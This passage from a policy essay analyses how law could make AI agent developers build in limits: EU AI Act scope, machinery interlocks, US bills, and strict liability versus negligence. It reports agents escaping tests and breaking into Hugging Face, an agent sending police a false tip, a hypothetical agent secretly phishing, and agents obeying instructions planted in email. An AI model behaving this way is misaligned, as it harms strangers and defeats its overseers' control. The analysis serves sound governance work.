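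These articles apply to few agents that move money or delete files, because the Act classifies systems mainly by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and safety components in critical infrastructure.

| What the agent does | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts job applications | Yes | Recruitment is on the list |
| Scores people who apply for loans | Yes | Credit scoring is on the list |
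| Runs a safety system in an electricity network | Yes | It is a safety component of critical infrastructure |
| Pays a company's suppliers | Generally no | The list does not include business payments |
| Issues refunds for an online shop | Generally no | The list does not include customer service |
| Writes and runs code on a company's servers | Generally no | The list does not include programming |

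The design duties therefore apply to a simple program that ranks CVs but may not apply to an agent with access to a company's entire bank balance. Lawmakers were largely concerned with discrimination and physical safety. The list makes sense for those purposes, but it is poorly suited to the danger created by an agent's permissions.

A general agent can also become high-risk after its sale. If a customer uses one to sort CVs, the customer may take on the provider's duties, and the original builder must usually supply information and technical access unless it had ruled out such uses. The provider's duties may then fall on a customer that cannot change the software.

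No duty for high-risk systems applies yet. The rules for the listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. Even then, providers will assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses, so the developer will often be the one inspecting a system before an accident.

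The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind most agents. Providers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission and assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, according to the European Commission. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that these risks include loss of control and cyber offence. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

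The Commission gained powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, including the power to inspect models. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* sets out how providers must open a model to the Commission and how the Commission appoints independent experts to help. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin pointed out in The Next Web that refusing information or blocking an evaluation can itself lead to a fine. Before it had these powers, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months, until the company agreed in June. Inspectors can now find a missing safeguard before anyone is harmed, but they will still have to argue about whether the law required it, because the model rules, like Article 9, do not prescribe devices.

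### How the rules for machines differ

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is much more concrete. It replaces a 2006 directive, keeps most of that directive's rules on guards, and is due to apply from January 2027. It starts from the same order of preference as ISO 12100, then describes what the guards must do.

An interlocked guard that opens must prevent dangerous movement from starting until it is closed, and opening it must trigger a stop. If a worker could reach a blade before it stops turning, the guard must also stay locked until the danger has passed. If a part is missing or broken, the machine must not start, or must stop if it is already running. Guards must not be easy to bypass. Most machines need an emergency stop, with exceptions for those where it would not reduce the risk.

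These rules specify what an interlock must do and let the manufacturer choose the switch or lock. An inspector can open the guard and see whether the blade stops. Article 9 of the AI Act has no such test, because two competent inspectors could disagree about whether a risk is acceptable.

A similar rule for an agent that makes payments could require that the agent be unable to send more than a limit set by the account holder, unless the account holder confirms the payee and amount through a channel the agent cannot use. It could also require that no payment go through if the program that checks payments fails, and that nothing the agent reads or writes can change the limit. Developers could meet these requirements with very different designs, and an inspector could test whether each requirement is met.

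According to the European Parliament, the Machinery Regulation also requires an independent body, rather than the manufacturer, to certify six higher-risk categories of machinery. One of these categories is safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. If the same approach applied to agents, a classifier like the one in Claude Code might need outside testing before a developer could rely on it as a safeguard, but a fixed spending cap would not.

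AI in machines will eventually have to meet both the AI Act's design duties and the rules on guards under a single law. The 2026 amendments took machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*), but the Commission must write that regime's requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. A robot arm controlled by an agent will then have to meet both sets of requirements. No comparable law will set requirements as concrete as the rules on guards for an agent that works only through software.

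### The Commission's inquiries and the exemption for testing

The summer's break-ins have become the first test of the duties on advanced models. In August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that one topic was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Such an environment is an interlock, though no article of the Act requires that particular one.

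OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. A decision to open proceedings could be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc. So far the Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

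It is disputed whether the EU AI Act applied. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is put on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and the Commission compared the event to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes both positions.

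Scannell's reading fits the words of the exemption better, at least for the research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It is less convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to describe planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody planned this one. The Commission may have a stronger argument based on the duty to assess risks. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. However, OpenAI would have owed that assessment only for models the Act covers.

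The dispute shows a weakness in any mandate that takes effect only when a product is sold. Exempting research makes sense for a product that can hurt people only after it leaves the factory, but a capable agent can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. A legislature could address this by requiring containment for any test in which a model has tools and the ability to attack other computers. Enforcing that rule would require inspectors inside the laboratories, and developers would have to reveal models they now keep secret.

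### Two bills in the US Congress

US lawmakers have proposed less than this. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, a year from the bill becoming law to publish standards for deploying agents securely. The standards would cover checking what agents do, evaluating their security and reliability, and keeping logs that nobody can alter. Organisations would also keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of their agents.

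Most organisations could ignore the standards, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Government purchasing can change a whole market if developers prefer to sell one version of a product to everyone. However, the measures Sabin describes mostly show what agents are doing. A log can help an investigator identify the agent that emptied an account, but it doesn't stop the payment. The standards also focus more on how agents are deployed than on how they are designed, although NIST could include permission limits in its guidelines.

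Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, released a draft of his AI AGENT Act in June and has since introduced a bill. He wants to create a federal registry of trusted agents and require agents to operate like fiduciaries, who must by law act in a client's interest, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The Federal Trade Commission would create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents and assess their security practices, according to Sabin.

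Those bodies could require interlocks indirectly by refusing to approve agents without them. The fiduciary duty works more like liability, because someone has to decide afterward whether the agent served its user. The duty would also have done little for Hugging Face, which was not the agents' user. So neither bill mandates interlocks, although both could make a mandate easier to write later. A third bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the government an external stop by letting the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous.

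All three are unlikely to become law. Few AI bills have advanced far in this Congress, and in September US officials urged other G20 governments to take a hands-off approach. The Gottheimer and Lawler bill does have support from companies including Palo Alto Networks and GoDaddy, perhaps because voluntary standards cost them little.

### Paperwork, frozen designs and late standards

Broad duties may produce more documents than design changes. The EU's code of practice includes a commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. In October the Commission published a separate report on how to interpret that commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), with a detailed checklist for assigning four kinds of responsibility. Developers also have to work out what the EU AI Act means by appropriate mitigation, and *Risk reasonableness and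 residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for deciding this.

Some of this paperwork is useful. At OpenAI, one person with clear responsibility for escapes might have connected the July outage with what another team had seen in May. Written duties can also matter in court, where a breach may count as evidence that a product was defective. But a company can assign every responsibility on the checklist without adding any limits to an agent, so lawmakers who want to change designs need to say what the design must achieve.

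Precise rules can lock in whatever seemed sensible when lawmakers wrote them. A few years ago, a legislature might well have required a person to approve every consequential action. In Anthropic's test, a classifier has since caught far more dangerous commands than people did. A company bound by the older rule would still have had to keep asking for approvals.

Rules about functions avoid much of this problem, and the EU already has one for software. Since 2019, its payment law has required banks and other payment providers to confirm most electronic payments with two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, providers must also tie the approval to the exact amount and payee, so a fraudster can't reuse it for a different transfer. Banks choose the technology, and small or low-risk payments can be exempt. In 2024 the European Banking Authority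 and the European Central Bank reported that card fraud was about ten times as common when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the check may not apply. Payments abroad are riskier for other reasons too, so the rule probably explains only part of the difference.

A functional rule works only if a machine can recognise the dangerous action, such as a payment, a request to read a password, or a request to send data to a new address. Working out what a user meant by "clean up old branches" requires interpretation, and a legislator is unlikely to know more about that problem than the developer does. Supporters of a mandate can accept this and ask for hard limits only on actions that are easy to define and difficult to reverse, which would leave much of an agent's behaviour to training, monitoring or liability.

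The delay to the AI Act supports the complaint that standards arrive late. According to Danish Standards, one reason for the new dates was to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties begin. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, based on 15 interviews and a workshop, found significant practical hurdles even before the first provisions had taken full effect. Developers will have released several generations of agents between the Act's original deadline and December 2027. Payment companies also missed their deadline, and regulators extended it to the end of 2020 for online card payments.

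A legislature can sometimes impose a mandate before a full set of standards exists. The Commission began enforcing the rules on advanced models on time, with a code of practice in place of formal standards. The basic rules for machine guards are short enough to appear in the law itself, while technical committees work out how strong a lock must be. A legislature could likewise require a payment limit and an external stop by statute now and let standards bodies settle the measurements. Requiring an interlock such as CaMeL would be harder because it makes agents less useful. Lawmakers would have to decide which agents justify that loss, and the answer could change with the next model.

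## The case for making developers pay for harm

Supporters of liability argue on economic grounds that developers, rather than lawmakers, should decide which limits an agent needs, and should pay for the harm if they decide badly.

### Finding the cheapest level of precaution

Precautions cost money, and so do accidents. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, adds the two together. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, writes *x* for the amount spent on precautions and *p*(*x*) for the chance of an accident. Spending more lowers that chance, but each extra euro achieves less than the one before. If an accident would cause harm *H*, the total expected cost to society is

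*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

and the best level of precaution is the one that makes this sum as small as possible. Beyond that point, another euro of precaution saves less than a euro of expected harm. Some risk usually remains, because the last of it tends to be the most expensive to remove.

The American judge Learned Hand had reached a similar idea decades earlier in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the loss if it did (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Under the Hand test, an owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*.

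Consider an agent that handles payments for thousands of businesses, where one bad failure would cost €500 million. Its developer can choose between three designs, with these yearly figures:

| Design | Cost of precautions | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interlock | €0 | 2% | €10 million | €10 million |
| Basic limits, such as payment caps | €2 million | 0.8% | €4 million | €6 million |
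| Human sign-off on every irreversible action | €7 million | 0.5% | €2.5 million | €9.5 million |

A developer that pays for all the harm bears the total costs in the last column, so it chooses the basic limits even if no regulator requires them. If it paid for none of the harm, it would compare only the costs of the precautions and choose no interlock.

The Hand test gives the same answer if a court applies it one step at a time. The basic limits cost €2 million and remove €6 million of expected harm, so a careful developer would adopt them. Moving from those limits to sign-off costs another €5 million and removes only €1.5 million more. But a court that compared sign-off with no interlock at all would weigh a burden of €7 million against a saving of €7.5 million, and would wrongly find the developer negligent for not requiring sign-off. A legislature could make the same mistake. The estimated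 benefit of sign-off is also generous, because it assumes that people read what they approve.

Sign-off becomes the best choice once the possible harm exceeds about €1.7 billion. Liability would therefore give a developer a reason to add sign-off if it sold the same agent to much larger businesses, whereas a law that required the basic limits would need amending. This ability to adjust is the main attraction of liability as a way to improve upstream design.

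A developer may adopt the basic limits even if it expects to pay for only part of the harm. If it expects to pay a share *s*, having no interlock costs it 10*s* million euros and the basic limits cost it 2 + 4*s* million, so it adopts the limits whenever *s* is more than a third. However, the developer relies on its own estimate of the risk. If it expects to pay for half the harm but thinks accidents are half as likely as they are, it acts as though it would pay for a quarter and leaves the limits out. OpenAI misjudged the danger in July, so even full liability might not have led it to do enough.

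### How much care, and how much activity

Strict liability and negligence both give this developer a financial reason to adopt the basic limits. Under strict liability, adopting them brings its total costs to an average of €6 million a year, the lowest available. Under negligence, if courts treat the basic limits as reasonable care, the developer can spend €2 million a year on them instead of the €10 million it would expect to pay in damages without them. It then owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the victims bear €4 million a year.

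Courts need much more information to reach the right result under negligence than under strict liability. Under both rules a court has to establish what the agent did and how much harm it caused, but under negligence it also has to work out something like the table above and find out what the developer did. Some kinds of care leave no evidence. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, and the attention an engineer gives to a monitoring alert is similar. A developer gains little in a negligence case from care that no court can see, but under strict liability that care reduces the damages the developer owes by preventing accidents.

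The rules also differ in how they affect the activity level, which is how much of a risky activity people do rather than how carefully they do it. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses the example of taxis. Careful taxi drivers still hit some pedestrians. Under negligence, they owe nothing for those accidents, so competition keeps fares too low to cover the harm and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of the accidents and people take fewer taxis.

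For agents, the activity level includes the number of copies a developer runs and the number of accounts it connects them to. Suppose *z* agents bring their developer and its customers a benefit *b*(*z*), and each agent carries the same cost of precaution and expected harm. Society does best when

*b*(*z*) − *z*(*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*)

is as large as possible. A careful developer under negligence ignores the harm and maximises *b*(*z*) − *zx* instead, so it runs too many agents.

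The same reasoning applies to whether to release an agent at all. Suppose the payments agent is worth €5 million a year to its developer and customers, before the cost of limits and accidents, and the accidents hurt only strangers. Under negligence, the developer buys the basic limits for €2 million, releases the agent, and shares a gain of €3 million with its customers. Strangers lose €4 million, so society is €1 million worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would also have to pay for the strangers' losses. The agent would then cost €6 million and bring in €5 million, so the developer would not release it.

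This result assumes that only the developer can prevent accidents. When victims can also take precautions, Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and harm alone gives both sides the right activity level, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. Companies such as Hugging Face can secure their own servers, but they have less reason to if someone else pays for every break-in. Courts can reduce this problem by refusing compensation to careless victims, as the law in many places already allows.

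Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, has modelled liability for AI that helps both attackers and defenders. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), compensation weakens victims' defences and raises attackers' profits, so the best level of liability can be partial or even zero. Gans also considers guardrails that leave productive uses intact. Under strong competition, society does best if every provider has them, but each provider is tempted to remove its own unless liability is high enough. In the model, liability becomes redundant if the law requires every provider to keep the guardrails. The model covers people who use AI to attack others, rather than agents that exceed their instructions, but it gives some support to a mandate where lawmakers can identify a guardrail that barely hinders honest users.

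### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has made the fullest case for applying strict liability to advanced AI. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) objects that courts usually ask narrow questions in negligence cases. If the driver of a large SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. Weil expects courts similarly to ask whether AI developers followed established safety practices, but not whether they should have built such a system, given how little anyone knows about making it safe.

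Weil gives the example of a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. The victims can't hold the user liable, because the user had no way of knowing. To win a negligence case against the developer, they would have to identify a precaution that would have prevented the thefts, and there may not have been one.

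Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, would therefore treat developing frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The developer would pay for harm arising from those dangers even if it had followed every best practice, because they may not be enough. If no known technique makes a model safe, a developer that expects to pay has a reason to wait until one does.

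Weil also argues that liability can work while people disagree about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to settle on an estimate of the risk before it can write a sensible rule, but a court waits to see what harm occurs. That is an advantage when experts disagree as widely as they do about AI. But under liability, the developer still has to estimate the risk before releasing the agent, and its estimate may be too low.

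Ordinary damages cannot deter a disaster so large that the developer could never pay for it. Weil therefore proposes adding punitive damages in near misses, where an agent causes harm that a court can compensate and the evidence suggests it could easily have been much worse. Suppose a catastrophe would cost €1 trillion, and 1,000 near misses happen for every catastrophe. Adding €1 billion to the damages in each near miss would make developers pay the full expected cost. If only ten near misses happen for every catastrophe, the added damages would have to be €100 billion each time, which few companies could pay. Weil accepts that the method fails when near misses are rare.

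The break-in at Hugging Face looks like the kind of case Weil has in mind, because the agents could presumably have done far more damage than they did. A large punitive award might also have given Hugging Face a stronger reason to sue. But the court would have had to estimate how likely a disaster had been and how much harm it would have done, which is harder than the calculation that strict liability was supposed to spare the court.

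In an online discussion, Weil concedes that the prospect of punitive damages could also lead developers to eliminate small accidents, which serve as warnings, without doing much about large ones. For example, a developer could train an agent to avoid petty theft without making it less likely to break out of test environments. Weil would therefore link the award to how much the precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one, but courts would struggle to measure that.

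Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also proposes measures that would need legislation, including compulsory insurance for training and deploying advanced systems. Part of any punitive damages would go into a fund for AI safety. Weil sees limits to liability. It gives companies little reason to pay for safety research that benefits their rivals equally, and it is hard to apply to harms with long chains of causes, such as those that result when one company's release pushes competitors to rush.

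### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, has disagreed with Weil since 2024 about tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung had described it as mostly a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrived. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan now argues that negligence is a better basis for that liability than Weil allows.

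Ramakrishnan argues that negligence also covers the decision to release a model. Releasing one despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless, whatever precautions the developer took. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British case about a cricket ball that hit a woman outside the ground, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot avoid creating a substantial risk.

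Juries hear a broad instruction about reasonable care that doesn't mention activity levels, and they are unlikely to sympathise with a developer that argues nobody could have controlled its model. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had used that excuse after its model behaved dangerously. Each developer whose model had done so said it had taken reasonable precautions.

Both scholars seem right, but about different decisions. A jury could well find that a company was careless to release an agent it knew would steal. But *Lance* concerned a drug that nobody should take. Most agents are useful to most of their customers, so they are more like Weil's SUV. A court is unlikely to find a developer negligent for connecting a reasonably safe payments agent to 20,000 businesses instead of 10,000. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the harm those extra connections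 caused, but under negligence it mostly would not.

Ramakrishnan's other main argument is that strict liability can lead a developer to hold back a worthwhile agent when some of the benefits go to people who never pay the developer. If the agent in the earlier example also brings €3 million a year to outsiders, such as suppliers who get their money sooner, it is worth €8 million to society and costs €6 million, so it should go ahead. Under strict liability the developer still compares the €6 million with the €5 million that it and its customers receive, so it holds back an agent that it would release under negligence.

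The same pressure would affect what developers let their models do. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever somebody uses an answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse too often. Ramakrishnan notes that liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market, or reduced their production, even though they greatly benefit the public.

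Shavell and Weil would use subsidies to account for such benefits. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell 2018) argues that strict liability combined with a subsidy is the right response in principle. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a developer's incentive to have its AI refuse to give a particular answer, since refusing would still save the developer the expected damages. Only a subsidy for specific abilities in specific circumstances would change that incentive, and no government is likely to run one.

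The reply is persuasive for models that give information, but less so for many of the agents that need interlocks. When an agent pays an invoice, for example, most of the benefit goes to the two businesses involved, and the developer can charge at least one of them. An agent that finds security flaws in widely used software is a harder case, since millions of people benefit from the repairs without paying.

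Strict liability for every misuse would also produce results almost nobody wants. Ramakrishnan describes a model that teaches programming so well that one pupil learns to steal from cryptocurrency accounts. Weil's proposal avoids this by covering only abnormal dangers, but courts would have to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. The ability to attack a power grid without human help would surely qualify, and the ability to find flaws in complicated software might. Ramakrishnan sees no way to draw the line without the judgements about risk and benefit that courts already make in negligence cases.

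US courts might not adopt the proposal anyway. They generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both highly dangerous and uncommon, and they have mostly refused to apply it to companies that merely sell dangerous things. Weil answers that training frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes enormous computing power, but Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread to many more developers. Shavell rejects the requirement that the activity be uncommon, and it would be odd to relax the rule for a dangerous activity because more people had taken it up. Porcaro, who favours strict liability, notes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical injury or property damage, while agents more often steal data or lose money.

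The two positions may differ little in practice. Ramakrishnan would let injured people take their case to a jury without specific evidence of carelessness when a model has plainly malfunctioned, for instance by stealing. The victims in Weil's phishing example would then have a good chance of winning, though a developer that could prove its care would still not have to pay.

Ramakrishnan also thinks that liability of either kind can discourage developers from looking for dangers. A company that tests its agent and records what it finds creates evidence that victims can use, and proof that it knew of a risk can lead to punitive damages. So although he defends negligence against strict liability, he also calls for regulation, with government bodies or independent experts empowered to check that developers investigate and reduce the risks.

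### Whether market pressure already does the job

Liability is worth its cost only if it improves on what developers would do anyway. Shavell, whose work underlies much of the case for liability, has doubted that it improves the safety of many ordinary products. In "The Uneasy Case for Product Liability" (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued that the threat of lawsuits adds little for widely sold goods, because buyers avoid dangerous products and regulators restrict them. They cited research on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine that found little evidence that liability made products safer. They also estimated that legal and administrative expenses come to about a dollar for every dollar victims receive.

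Legal costs on that scale would wipe out the savings in the earlier example. With the basic limits in place, a strictly liable developer pays victims €4 million a year on average. Another €4 million in legal costs would raise the total from €6 million to €10 million, which is what society bears with no interlock and no lawsuits. A single €500 million claim would probably cost much less to litigate per euro than thousands of small ones, so the actual legal costs should be lower. Under negligence, a careful developer would pay damages less often but might spend more to prove that it was careful.

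John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in the same year with "The Easy Case for Products Liability Law". They argued that research on a few products could not support such a broad conclusion about deterrence. They also objected to judging the law only by its effect on accidents, because the law also gives injured people a way to hold a manufacturer accountable for wronging them. The second point matters to a clinic's patients whose records an agent has published, but it has little bearing on which rule produces better design.

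The doubts that Polinsky and Shavell raised depend on buyers knowing about the danger. Shavell's 1980 article explains why, using food poisoning in restaurants. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, a dirty one loses business and has to clean up, even without liability. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals, so none spends enough. Buyers of agents are closer to the second situation, given that Staufer and colleagues found no public information for more than half of their safety entries. Large businesses can protect themselves by testing an agent or demanding a guarantee, but small ones usually can't.

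Weil points out that users can at least switch to a competitor or demand compensation, whereas people with no connection to the developer have no such leverage. A buyer might even prefer a more dangerous agent if it works faster and its accidents harm only other people.

Bad publicity protects strangers to some extent. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that lawsuits deter companies more by damaging their reputations than by making them pay. But the public has to find out about the harm first, and lawsuits are one way it does. Hugging Face could announce its own break-in, but a small supplier that loses a payment to a hijacked agent may never learn which developer's model was involved.

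The argument against product liability is therefore weakest for agents that can harm strangers, especially while few regulations limit what those agents can do. But if an interlock mandate already required developers to install the most valuable limits, the threat of lawsuits would do less to improve safety, and its legal costs would be harder to justify.

### Who supports liability in 2026

In the United States, the Trump administration presents liability as an alternative to regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Taken literally, Bessent's sentence describes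 strict liability, but existing law relies mostly on negligence. Weil warned in Bloomberg that current law may hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to the law.

The administration has since moved slightly towards regulation. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, the White House told AI companies to report such incidents and repair any harm. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, calls this the closest the administration has come to mandating anything from the leading developers. The instruction applies after an accident and doesn't require companies to change their designs.

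Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators from both parties to go beyond existing law and impose civil and criminal liability on both the makers and the users of advanced models. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push developers into their customers' businesses. Both effects seem plausible, because developers have little control over models they have published, and a developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to do their work itself.

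Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a liability framework after his company's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), it would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That would include OpenAI and its main rivals, but apparently not the developer of a simple accounting agent that pays the wrong supplier.

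European supporters of liability want it alongside regulation. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In a debate in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes, and asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Such an act could apply to an escape like the one in July even if the AI Act's research exemption prevented the Commission from acting on it.

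Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who led Parliament's work on the package that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But even once the Act's design duties apply, they will cover few of the agents that handle money. And the Commission's fines on developers do not compensate the people their agents harmed.

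## What liability law asks of agent developers

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 rules on defective products and covers AI agents that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. People who claim under it must show that a product was defective and caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Commission withdrew its separate directive on AI liability. In the United States, state courts have developed their own tests for defective designs over several decades. In both systems, the outcome of a case about an agent may depend on a limit that the developer left out.

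### When an agent counts as defective in Europe

Lawyers long disagreed about whether the 1985 rules covered software. The new directive counts software as a product, even when it runs on the developer's own servers, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A model inside another company's agent is a component. If the model is defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial agent is responsible for its defects.

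A deployer such as the online shop is not usually a manufacturer, but it can become one by substantially modifying the agent without the developer's consent. Connecting a powerful tool the developer never foresaw might count as such a modification.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. The test is what the public at large can expect, so one customer's unusual hopes don't count. Courts look at all the circumstances, and the directive lists several that suit agents well:

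| What a court considers | What it could mean for an agent |
|---|---|
| Foreseeable use, including mistakes through lack of concentration | People approve requests without reading them, so a confirmation step may not be enough |
| The ability to learn or gain features after sale | The developer is responsible for harmful behaviour it never planned |
| Other products that people will probably use with it | The developer has to think about the accounts and tools that customers connect |
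| Mandatory safety rules, including on cybersecurity | An agent without a safeguard that the law requires is probably defective |
| For a safety product, whether it prevented the damage | A separately sold guardrail may be defective if it lets a dangerous command through |

Under the directive, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so developers can't rely on a notice alone that the agent can make mistakes. But a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. A customer couldn't win just by pointing to a rival agent that keeps deleted files for 30 days, although the rival's design would be useful evidence of what people can expect.

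The AI Act's design duties will count among the mandatory safety rules once they apply, though for few of the agents that handle money.

### How the directive makes a defect easier to prove

An injured person seldom knows why an agent did something, while the developer has the logs, the test results and the engineers. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order can also require the developer to compile new documents from its records. Courts must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

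If a developer fails to disclose the evidence, courts presume that its product was defective. They also presume a defect if the product did not comply with a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, courts presume that it caused the damage if defects of that kind typically cause such damage.

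The presumption for complex cases will probably matter most for agents. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example and adds that claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works. Developers can rebut all these presumptions with evidence.

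These rules partly address Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers. Victims can still use a developer's test results against it, but a developer that tested nothing and kept no logs will have little evidence to rebut a presumption. Developers therefore have less reason to stay ignorant than they would if victims had to prove everything themselves.

### Updates and defences

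Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product left its hands. The new directive removes this defence for software that the manufacturer still controls, which it does for as long as it can supply updates. The developer of an agent that runs on its own servers therefore stays responsible for nearly the whole life of the product. If researchers publish a new way to hijack the agent and the developer doesn't fix the weakness, the missing update can count as a defect. The directive doesn't oblige developers to issue updates, but they must pay for the resulting damage if they fail to supply one needed for safety. This liability gives them a reason to keep the agent's limits up to date, which a fixed technical rule may not do.

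A developer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. It doesn't matter what the developer's own staff knew, so a company in OpenAI's position could not rely on its leaders being unaware of what another team had seen. Member states may remove this defence, at least for some kinds of product.

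Complying with a legal requirement is a full defence only if the requirement itself caused the defect. A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the developer's liability, so if an agent follows instructions that an attacker planted in an email, the developer would still owe the victim the full amount. Courts can reduce the award if the victim was also at fault, for instance by ignoring a security update. Developers cannot use their terms of service to limit what they owe an injured person.

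### The losses that the directive leaves out

People can use all these rules to claim only for certain kinds of damage. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property that people use only for work, and data that they use for work even some of the time. It also excludes pure economic loss, which is financial loss that doesn't result from an injury or from damage to property or data. It doesn't cover leaks of private information by themselves, although data protection law may provide compensation.

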